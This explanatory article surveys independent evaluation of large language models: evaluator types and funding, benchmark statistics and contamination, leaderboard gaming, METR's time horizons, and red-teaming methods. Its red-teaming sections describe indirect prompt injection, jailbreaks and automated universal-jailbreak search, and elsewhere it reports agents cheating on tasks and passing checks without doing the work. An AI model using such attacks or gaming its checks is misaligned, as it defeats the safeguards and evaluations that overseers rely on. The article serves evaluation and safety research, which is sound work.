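# Independent evaluation and red-teaming of large language models

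## What independent evaluation of a language model involves

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to reply to text with more text, such as answers, summaries or computer code. Programmers don't write its behaviour line by line, so nobody can tell from its code what it will do. The people who build, buy and regulate such models have to find out by testing them, and the general name for this work is evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models and systems, or of the organisations that run them. It distinguishes this from verification, which means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training.

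An evaluation is independent, roughly, when someone other than the developer carries it out and is free to report the result. Developers know their own models best and test them at length, but they cannot foresee every way a model might do harm once other people use it. Brundage and colleagues also point out that developers are judging the safety of a product they are in a hurry to sell. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, regards even an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses, and considers the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe on that basis.

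### The model and the system around it

A model is the neural network that training produces, including its weights, which are the numbers set during training. A system is an application that a company builds with that model, along with an interface, data, safety filters and a particular set of users. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) make this distinction in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* and note that one model can be used in many systems with quite different risks.

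A pharmacy chain might build a health chatbot by licensing a model from a large developer, instructing it to answer customers' questions about medicines, connecting it to a drug database and adding a filter that passes emergencies to a human. The model itself is unchanged, but a person may now consult the system built around it before taking a second dose of a painkiller.

A finding about the model therefore does not automatically apply to the chatbot. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose tying each finding to a specific version, purpose and group of users, without assuming that it holds in another setting. In their example, the same model screens job applicants and drafts emails, and only the screening may need an outside check. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of the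 pharmacy chain would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. The two groups agree that both layers need checking, so they disagree mostly about where to send scarce evaluators first. Kalkar and colleagues complain that plans for outside verification have so far concentrated on models and catastrophic risks at the expense of everyday uses.

Testing a model on its own is also difficult. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that when a system has one task, the evaluator knows what to measure and what inputs to expect, and someone else can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators measure broad qualities such as reasoning or bias instead. Someone still has to argue that a reasoning score is relevant to how the model answers a question about painkillers.

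### Capability, tendency and safeguards

A capability test shows whether a model can do something when testers try hard to elicit it, such as pass a pharmacology exam, break into a network or explain how to grow a dangerous virus. A test of behavioural tendency (often called "propensity" in the literature) shows what the model does in ordinary use, including whether it flatters, deceives or cheats, or guesses at a child's dose when it should ask for the child's weight. A safeguard test shows whether the protections hold when someone tries to get round them, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model ignore its rules. Hurel and colleagues list a further type, the human uplift evaluation, which measures how much a model would help a malicious person with a harmful task.

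The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by Gray Swan, a company that tests models, gives separate scores for how well a model withstands attacks and how it behaves when nobody is attacking it. In November 2026, a single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking the chemical weapons safeguards on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. When working as an agent (carrying out tasks by itself), the same model cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. The two percentages are therefore not comparable, and neither measures how much chemistry the model knows.

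Which kind of test matters most depends on the reasons for thinking a model is safe. In the AXRP podcast episode *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, who founded the evaluation nonprofit METR, said it wanted to run whichever tests the case for safety most depended on. For the models of that time, those were capability tests, because a model's aims hardly matter if it cannot do the dangerous thing. Barnes expected that later models might require tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) and of control (whether people can contain it if it doesn't).

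In practice the categories overlap. A model that has learned to refuse requests for poisons has both a safeguard and a tendency. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) applies "propensity" both to cases where a user seeks instructions for self-harm and to cases where a user innocently asks for the right dose of a drug. Tendency also has several dimensions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and found that three factors explained most of the variation between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A health chatbot could do very well on refusal and badly on truthfulness.

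### One chatbot, five kinds of evidence

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to know whether its chatbot is fit to launch.

The cheapest way to start is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The company asks the chatbot a thousand questions about doses and drug interactions and compares its replies with pharmacists' answers. The company learns how often the chatbot is right on those questions and whether a rival does better, but it learns little about how the chatbot handles questions that nobody thought to include.

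Red-teamers then try to make the chatbot fail. One poses as a nurse to learn a lethal dose, another hides an instruction in an uploaded prescription, and a third keeps arguing for twenty messages. They are testing whether a determined person can make the chatbot do harm, and how. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a week without one doesn't prove that the chatbot is safe, since the next attacker may be better.

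The company then watches customers use the chatbot. People forget to mention the other medicine they take, misread "every four to six hours", or stop reading after the first line. A chatbot can give a correct answer and still leave someone worse off, so a test with users has to check whether people make sound decisions after consulting it.

The remaining two kinds of evidence concern the model's developer, and the pharmacy chain can seldom produce them itself. In a pre-release outside test, evaluators from another organisation get early access to the model and look for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. OpenAI describes three forms of this work: independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on tasks from their field. This work gives the pharmacy chain some assurance about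 the model, but little about doses. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators argue for outside testing during training, not just before public launch.

In an inside assessment, outside staff work at the company with access close to an employee's, follow training and decisions as they happen, and talk to the people responsible. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes this arrangement. The staff can establish whether the developer's public account of its risks and precautions matches its internal practice. An outside review can use some of the same material without placing staff at the company. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. If the model's developer had seen a new version inventing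 doses in its internal tests and released it anyway, this is the kind of work most likely to reveal it.

### First, second and third parties

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) places evaluations on a spectrum. In first-party evaluation, the developer's own staff do the testing. In second-party evaluation, the developer contracts someone else to do it. Third-party evaluation is independent, as when a university group opens an ordinary account, tests the chatbot and publishes what it finds. Longpre and colleagues credit third parties with a wider range of expertise, quicker responses to new problems and freedom from conflicts of interest.

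Hurel and colleagues draw the boundary elsewhere, counting any organisation distinct from the developer as a third party, even a firm the developer hires. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic and calls the result independent evaluation, but on the stricter scale it is second-party work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself has said pooled or government funding would be better.

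Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be financially independent because payment by the developer can create conflicts of interest, but they also see a problem with unpaid work. An unpaid evaluator who comes by invitation still works on the developer's terms, which can determine what the evaluator sees, for how long, and what becomes public. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets. An unpaid evaluator whose report the developer can cut may well be less independent than a paid one with an unrestricted right to publish.

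In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) say an independent evaluator must be able to judge and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. It must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue evaluating over time. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself. The Kenyan institute was not a contractor of the developers, but it is unclear whether it could have repeated the test alone.

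Using "third party" broadly, to mean any organisation separate from the developer, is more practical, as long as one also states who paid for the evaluation and on what terms wherever that could matter.

### The main evaluators

A handful of organisations do much of the best-known outside testing of the most advanced models.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests how far models can carry out substantial, general-purpose tasks by themselves. It says that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, though critics point to its people's close personal ties to them, as Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported.
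- Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. TIME described it in 2024 as a nonprofit.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, builds tools for examining how models behave.
- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. It is one of the evaluators named in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).
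- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and so runs on public money. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 across several areas that matter for security.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal government body, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the government turned its work towards national security, including hidden behaviour in adversaries' AI systems.

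Nonprofit status is a poor guide to who funds an evaluator, since a charity can run on donations, fees or both. Brundage and colleagues credit the two government institutes with finding, before release, safety problems that developers then fixed.

### History, to 2024

Academic researchers built many of the early benchmarks. Perhaps the most popular, Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as philosophy, medicine and law. OpenAI's o1 model had scored 92.3% on it by late 2024, according to TIME. That was close to the highest achievable score, because some of the official answers were wrong. Safety benchmarks also multiplied, with little agreement on which to use. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a count of 102 published since 2018, of which developers and researchers were using only 12 on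 the leading models in March 2024. In response, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran 24 models through the same five benchmarks. Red-teaming, which has its roots in computer security, spread from invited experts to the public. OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. At the hacker convention DEF CON 32, in 2024, participants received a statement of what a model was for, filed reports with statistical evidence of its flaws, and took disputes to an independent panel.

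Organisations that test models from outside date from the same few years. According to TIME, Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she believed a neutral third party should develop evaluations, and founded METR alone that year. Governments endorsed the idea at the Bletchley summit in Britain in 2023. The UK and the US set up institutes, and other countries followed. An early member of the US institute, the forerunner of CAISI, told Lawfare that its mandate covered guidelines, research and testing models before deployment. By 2024, METR, Apollo Research and the firm Gryphon had tested models from Anthropic or OpenAI before release. Kaiyom and colleagues complained that the wider research community could not corroborate the results, and that the UK institute had published findings on five models without naming them.

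## What benchmark scores can and cannot show

The pharmacy chain's test of its chatbot would produce a single score, say 80% correct. To get it, somebody has to choose the questions, decide how to put them to the chatbot, mark the replies and combine the marks. Any of these decisions can raise or lower the score even if the model stays the same.

### How a score is made

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) surveyed how researchers make these choices. The team searched the proceedings of six leading conferences from as early as 2018 through 2024, and 29 experts read the 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

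The designers wrote at least some of the items themselves in 43.3% of these benchmarks, took some from earlier benchmarks in 42.6%, and had a language model generate some in 31.2%. Drawing items at random from a defined range would justify treating the score as an estimate for the whole range, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any items this way. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles large numbers.

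Scores also depend on elicitation, or how testers draw out a model's abilities. A model may get one attempt or several, a bare question or some worked examples, a calculator or nothing. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under Vivaria, which seems to have elicited slightly more of their ability. Format rules can matter too. Some 21.1% of the benchmarks in the survey require replies in a structured data format such as JSON, so a model that gives the correct dose can still lose the mark because of a misplaced bracket.

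Most benchmarks mark a model's replies against an answer key. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% use exact matching for at least some items and 40.7% use nothing else. This is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but a reply of "two tablets" would fail if a strict key had "2 tablets". For computer code, a program can run the model's work and check the result. Such a check covers only what its programmer thought of, and a model can sometimes pass it without doing the job, so METR's staff check suspicious runs by hand before counting them. Human raters, whom 13.0% of benchmarks use, can judge a whole piece of work but cost far more. They also tend to be harsher. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when the scoring is holistic. In 17.1% of benchmarks, a second language model marks the replies, which is fast but introduces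 that model's own errors.

A simple average would count ten near-identical questions about paracetamol ten times. METR therefore gives each task a weight of one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. An average can also hide a serious weakness. A chatbot that gets 95% on adult doses and 50% on children's doses will score 80% overall if two-thirds of the questions are about adults and the rest are about children.

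### Why 84% may not beat 80%

Suppose the chain's pharmacists have time to mark only 200 replies, and the chatbot gets 160 of them right. A different 200 questions from the same pool would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. If $p$ is the share of right answers and $n$ is the number of questions, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

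For a score of 80% on 200 test items, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 200, or about 2.8 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 5.5 points, so the result is compatible with a true score between about 74.5% and 85.5%.

A rival chatbot scores 84% on another 200 questions, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The standard error of the gap between the two chatbots is the square root of 2.8² + 2.6², or 3.8 points. The gap is therefore 4 points, plus or minus 7.5, so the chain can't tell which chatbot is better. It would need to test each one on about 700 questions to distinguish a 4-point gap from chance.

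There is a cheaper way, which is to give both chatbots the same 200 questions and compare them item by item. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which is better, and the luck of drawing an easy or a hard set affects both equally. What remains is the questions on which they differ. If the chatbots differ on a share $q$ of the questions and the gap between their scores is $d$, the standard error of the gap is

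$$\sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{n}}$$

If only the rival is right on 10 questions and only the chain's chatbot is right on 2, the gap is still 4 points, but its range shrinks to 3.3 points either way, and the rival is probably better. If the split were 24 against 16, the gap would still be 4 points, but the range would be 6.2 points either way, and it would be unclear which model is better. So pairing helps most when the two models mostly succeed and fail on the same items, as models often do. METR relied on this when it compared its two pieces of software. The overall ranges for o3 overlapped almost completely, and the difference was visible only in the task-by-task comparison.

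These formulas assume that the questions are independent. A chatbot tends to get five questions about ibuprofen all right or all wrong, which makes the true uncertainty larger. Asking each question eight times averages out the chatbot's inconsistency but doesn't add any questions. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even when a standard error is reported, it measures only random variation, not a fault that pushes every answer in the same direction.

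### Contamination

A benchmark score can overstate how well a model will do on new questions if the test questions, or close copies of them, were in its training data. The model can then recall answers that it could not have worked out. This problem, called contamination, is more likely when a benchmark reuses old questions.

One way to check for contamination is to compare a model's results on public items with its results on private ones. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. About 15% of the tasks used to calculate it are public. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without those tasks. Most models' horizons rose or fell by 5–10%, but the horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

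That result may not be due to contamination, although it looks that way. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's gain over its predecessor on those tasks came from RE-Bench, a handful of machine-learning research problems that reward making something run faster or better. The model was also unusually good at other problems of this kind. METR suspected that the result reflected a real strength combined with a small number of tasks. The check is weak because the public and private tasks differed in kind, so memorization and skill would have produced much the same result. Rewriting the public tasks as new ones of the same type would better distinguish the two.

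### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer tell them apart, as happened to MMLU by 2024. METR's tasks reached that point in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so there were too few hard tasks to pin down where it starts to fail.

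Adding hard tasks helps. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the top of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Within months, models had become too capable for the added tasks, and in May METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026) had warned in April, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

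New benchmarks have the opposite bias. Designers mostly pick tasks that current models cannot do but might manage in a year or two, as one of the main contributors to the time-horizon work wrote in a January note on its limitations (METR, 2026). This choice of tasks partly explains both the low initial scores and the steep rise that follows.

### Construct validity

A score can be precise, uncontaminated and far from the ceiling and still measure the wrong thing. A benchmark has construct validity to the extent that doing well on it is evidence of the quality it is meant to measure. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined that quality, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. For instance, some benchmarks are meant to measure "harmlessness", a word that researchers use in different ways. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only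 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

These percentages are approximate because a language model did part of the screening, and when two experts coded the same paper, they agreed moderately well (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also stops at 2024. Still, if barely half of designers argue that their tests are valid, a buyer should not assume that a benchmark comes with such an argument.

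The argument has to connect the test to something outside it. For the pharmacy, that might be evidence that chatbots with higher scores lead to fewer dosing mistakes among customers. Such links can fail unexpectedly. The January METR note mentions, but does not explain, OpenAI's finding that the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. A correlation would be expected, because price ought to be a fair proxy for an engineer's hours, and hours predict success well on METR's own tasks.

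### Gaming a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, avoids several of these problems by having no fixed questions. New prompts arrive daily, so nobody can memorise the test. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings by assuming that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings.

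Developers can still tune their models for the Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had its own random error, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the true value. New votes after release would gradually correct that error, but they would not remove the advantage of a version selected for a style that Arena voters like.

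The companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%. They also trained models on mixtures containing increasing shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This resembles contamination, except that the model trains on similar questions rather than the test questions themselves. The experiment shows that a large gain is possible, but not how much of any company's rating came from training on Arena data.

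The Arena's organisers replied in 2025 that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. They disputed its figures on open models and argued that letting one developer submit more models for testing than another is not unfair. That answers the complaint about access better than the one about disclosure, since readers of the leaderboard could not tell how many attempts a developer had made to get a rating. Singh and colleagues also have a stake, because several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. They began their inquiry when they noticed that visitors were seeing Cohere's model less often than its rivals. They mainly propose publishing every score, including those from private tests, and limiting private versions to perhaps three at a time.

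### METR's time horizon

Percentages from different benchmarks do not share a scale, so scores from a series of tests that each saturated cannot form a single trend line from the models of 2019 to those of today. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed using the time humans take to complete a task as the common scale. The resulting chart became very influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer who described the benchmark as "many people's first introduction" to the case for taking AI seriously.

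Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and one of these is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. One eight-hour task is to make a piece of financial software run thirty times faster.

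The researchers then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. The baselines included more than 800 attempts and took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow time cannot distort much. If nobody had completed or attempted a task, the researchers estimated its length.

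Each model attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the decline:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. Fitting the curve to the results gives $h$, the time horizon, and $\beta$, which sets how steeply the curve falls. When $t$ equals $h$, $p$ is one half. A model with a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 1 would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. In the 2025 results, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

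A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster. The model succeeds about half the time across tasks of that length, but its chance of success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are also for people who are new to the job. When METR had contractors repeat work from its own codebase, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

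Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days.

### How well the time horizon holds up

Any one model's horizon is quite soft. The March METR note tried a series of reasonable changes to the analysis, with these results for Opus 4.6 or for recent models generally:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
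|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Leave out the public tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to just over 7 |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Leading models fall by perhaps 30%, possibly by nothing or by 60% |

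The first line is odd because giving a model credit for more successes lowers its horizon. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve, which moves the 50% point further out. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and brings the 50% point closer.

Most of METR's variations lower the time horizon, but others raise it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, and the horizons rose by 28–47%. If people often fail at a task, it is probably longer than the successful times suggest. In the same analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation.

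The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates because it depends on the ratios between them. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, however, and there is little evidence to rule one out. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's January 2026 suite, people had completed only five under timed conditions. The choice of tasks also matters. The January update changed or added many tasks, and the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

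Even when time horizons double at a steady rate, some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems without assuming that task difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time humans need. The refit found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

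The result extends to some domains outside software better than to others. The January METR note reports similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Kwa and colleagues also scored each of the original tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as a changing environment or scarce resources. Among tasks of a given length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at about the same rate on these as on the less messy ones.

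### The November 2026 update

METR replaced much of the saturated material in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. The new doubling time is about half the original seven months, but no shorter than the 89 days that METR calculated in January for models since 2024. The two recent figures therefore don't indicate further acceleration, and they are hard to compare because they are based on different tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

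The update also included tasks that no program can grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged whether they would use them. They found none good enough, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are improving on these kinds of tasks too. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to fit a curve, so nobody can say how fast models are improving at them.

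It would be unsurprising if models' judgment lagged behind their performance on tasks a computer can check. Developers train models heavily on such tasks because each check supplies an automatic reward. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration in benchmark scores was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that are easy to check, so both the tests and the training favor them.

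Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the consequences using data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Naam found that, at 80% success, time horizons estimated on METR's scale were 33 times longer than those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. Faisal puts the real-work horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

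The comparison is indirect because Naam's METR figures are converted from a general index of model ability, not measured by METR. If the companies measured task length by how long the work takes staff who know the code, METR's experiment with contractors suggests that this alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18, which would still leave part of the gap unexplained. Naam's data are a good reason not to give a model a week of someone's actual work just because it can finish week-long test tasks.

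### Paid freelance work as a test

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, and the score is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent scored 2.5% on the index in October 2025. METR's horizon for the leading models was already a few hours, so a reader could easily have expected a higher score. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, against about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index has about 240 projects, so the sampling error on 41.3% is about 6 points either way, much smaller than either the 20-point lead or the rise since October 2025.

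METR's measure depends on human times that are mostly estimates for the longest tasks, while the index depends on raters' opinions and on which projects it includes. Because these weaknesses differ and both measures rose steeply, the progress is hard to attribute to a quirk of either test. The measures are less useful to a client with a particular job in mind. The models' work still fell short of the professional's standard on more than half of the freelance projects, and the overall score doesn't predict which projects those will be.

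## What red-teaming finds and how its results are measured

A failure that turns up once in ten thousand conversations barely affects a benchmark score. Red-teamers are more likely to find it, because they can change their inputs whenever an attempt doesn't work. That freedom also makes it hard to express their results as a number that is meaningful outside the exercise.

### Who attacks, and for how long

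In expert red-teaming, people who know a field, such as toxicology or network security, look for problems that nobody has listed yet. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that OpenAI's red-teaming lead, Lama Ahmad, told a workshop in October 2024 that the company's network of outside testers is meant to do this and that their work leads to new evaluations. Experts often have to judge the model's replies too, because a layperson can't tell a working recipe for poison gas from a plausible one that wouldn't work. The search has no natural end, so it tends to last as long as the organiser can get the experts' time.

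A public competition gives hundreds or thousands of strangers set goals and a limited time to achieve them. Gray Swan hosted a large one on indirect prompt injection, sponsored by AISI and leading developers. In this type of attack, someone plants instructions for an AI agent in material that it reads while working. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people took part. The main rounds ran over two weeks and covered 37 forbidden behaviours. The organisers disguised the models' names so that participants could not pick models with a reputation for weakness. Participants saw each reply immediately and then decided whether to submit the attack for judging.

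In automated red-teaming, a program writes attacks, reads the replies and tries again, and another model usually judges the results. The main attraction is the number of attacks it can try. A developer can also rerun the program after changing the system, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argues that red-teaming has to be repeated because of such changes. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes how the company used automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests, and then extended GPT-5.6's defences to cover more of them.

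Safeguard-focused red-teaming has the narrower goal of getting past a particular defence to obtain material that the developer's policy forbids. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such project. The two government bodies attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, a defence system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, both before and after release. They had unusually deep access, and Anthropic also gave them its list of prohibited requests and its criteria for judging replies. The exercise therefore tested how well the safeguards enforced Anthropic's policy, not whether the policy was good. Red-teaming designs can overlap, and in this project the government experts also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

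### What the attack success rate is a share of

Most of these exercises produce an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge decides produced the forbidden result. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the Gray Swan competition, participants had 271,588 chats with the agents, submitted 67,634 attacks for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, so the success rate is 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission. The second figure is higher because participants had seen the agent's reply before they submitted an attack, and presumably they did not submit most of the obvious failures.

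Other exercises measure results in different ways. In an earlier and larger competition, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also reports that when researchers reused a selected set of those attacks, most models produced nearly every forbidden behaviour within ten queries. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 11 tasks and 217 active players, about 98% of whom solved the introductory task and 34% the final one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks.

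| Source | What the percentage is a share of | Attackers' success |
|---|---|---|
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | All chats | 3.2% |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Attacks submitted for judging | 12.8% |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Forbidden behaviours, with ten queries and selected attacks | Nearly 100% for most models |
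| Bozdemir and colleagues | Active players attempting the final task of a contest | About 34% |
| OpenAI | Requests in a private set that the model did not refuse | 8.5% |

Readers cannot rank the safety of these systems from the last column, but comparisons within one test are more reliable. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's set, so Astra is probably harder to break in this way. But a new model would have an advantage if OpenAI built the set from attacks that had worked on older models.

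### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working each time someone tries it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

where $p$ is the chance per attempt. For 100 attempts this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A tester who reports single attempts would give the model a success rate of 1%, and a tester who allows 100 would give it 63%, without any difference in the model or the attack.

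Published studies have compared attacks that were given different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper in which a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. The new method had 392 chances at each request and needed only one success, while the testers judged only one reply per request for the established method. With 392 independent chances, an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed on 98% of requests.

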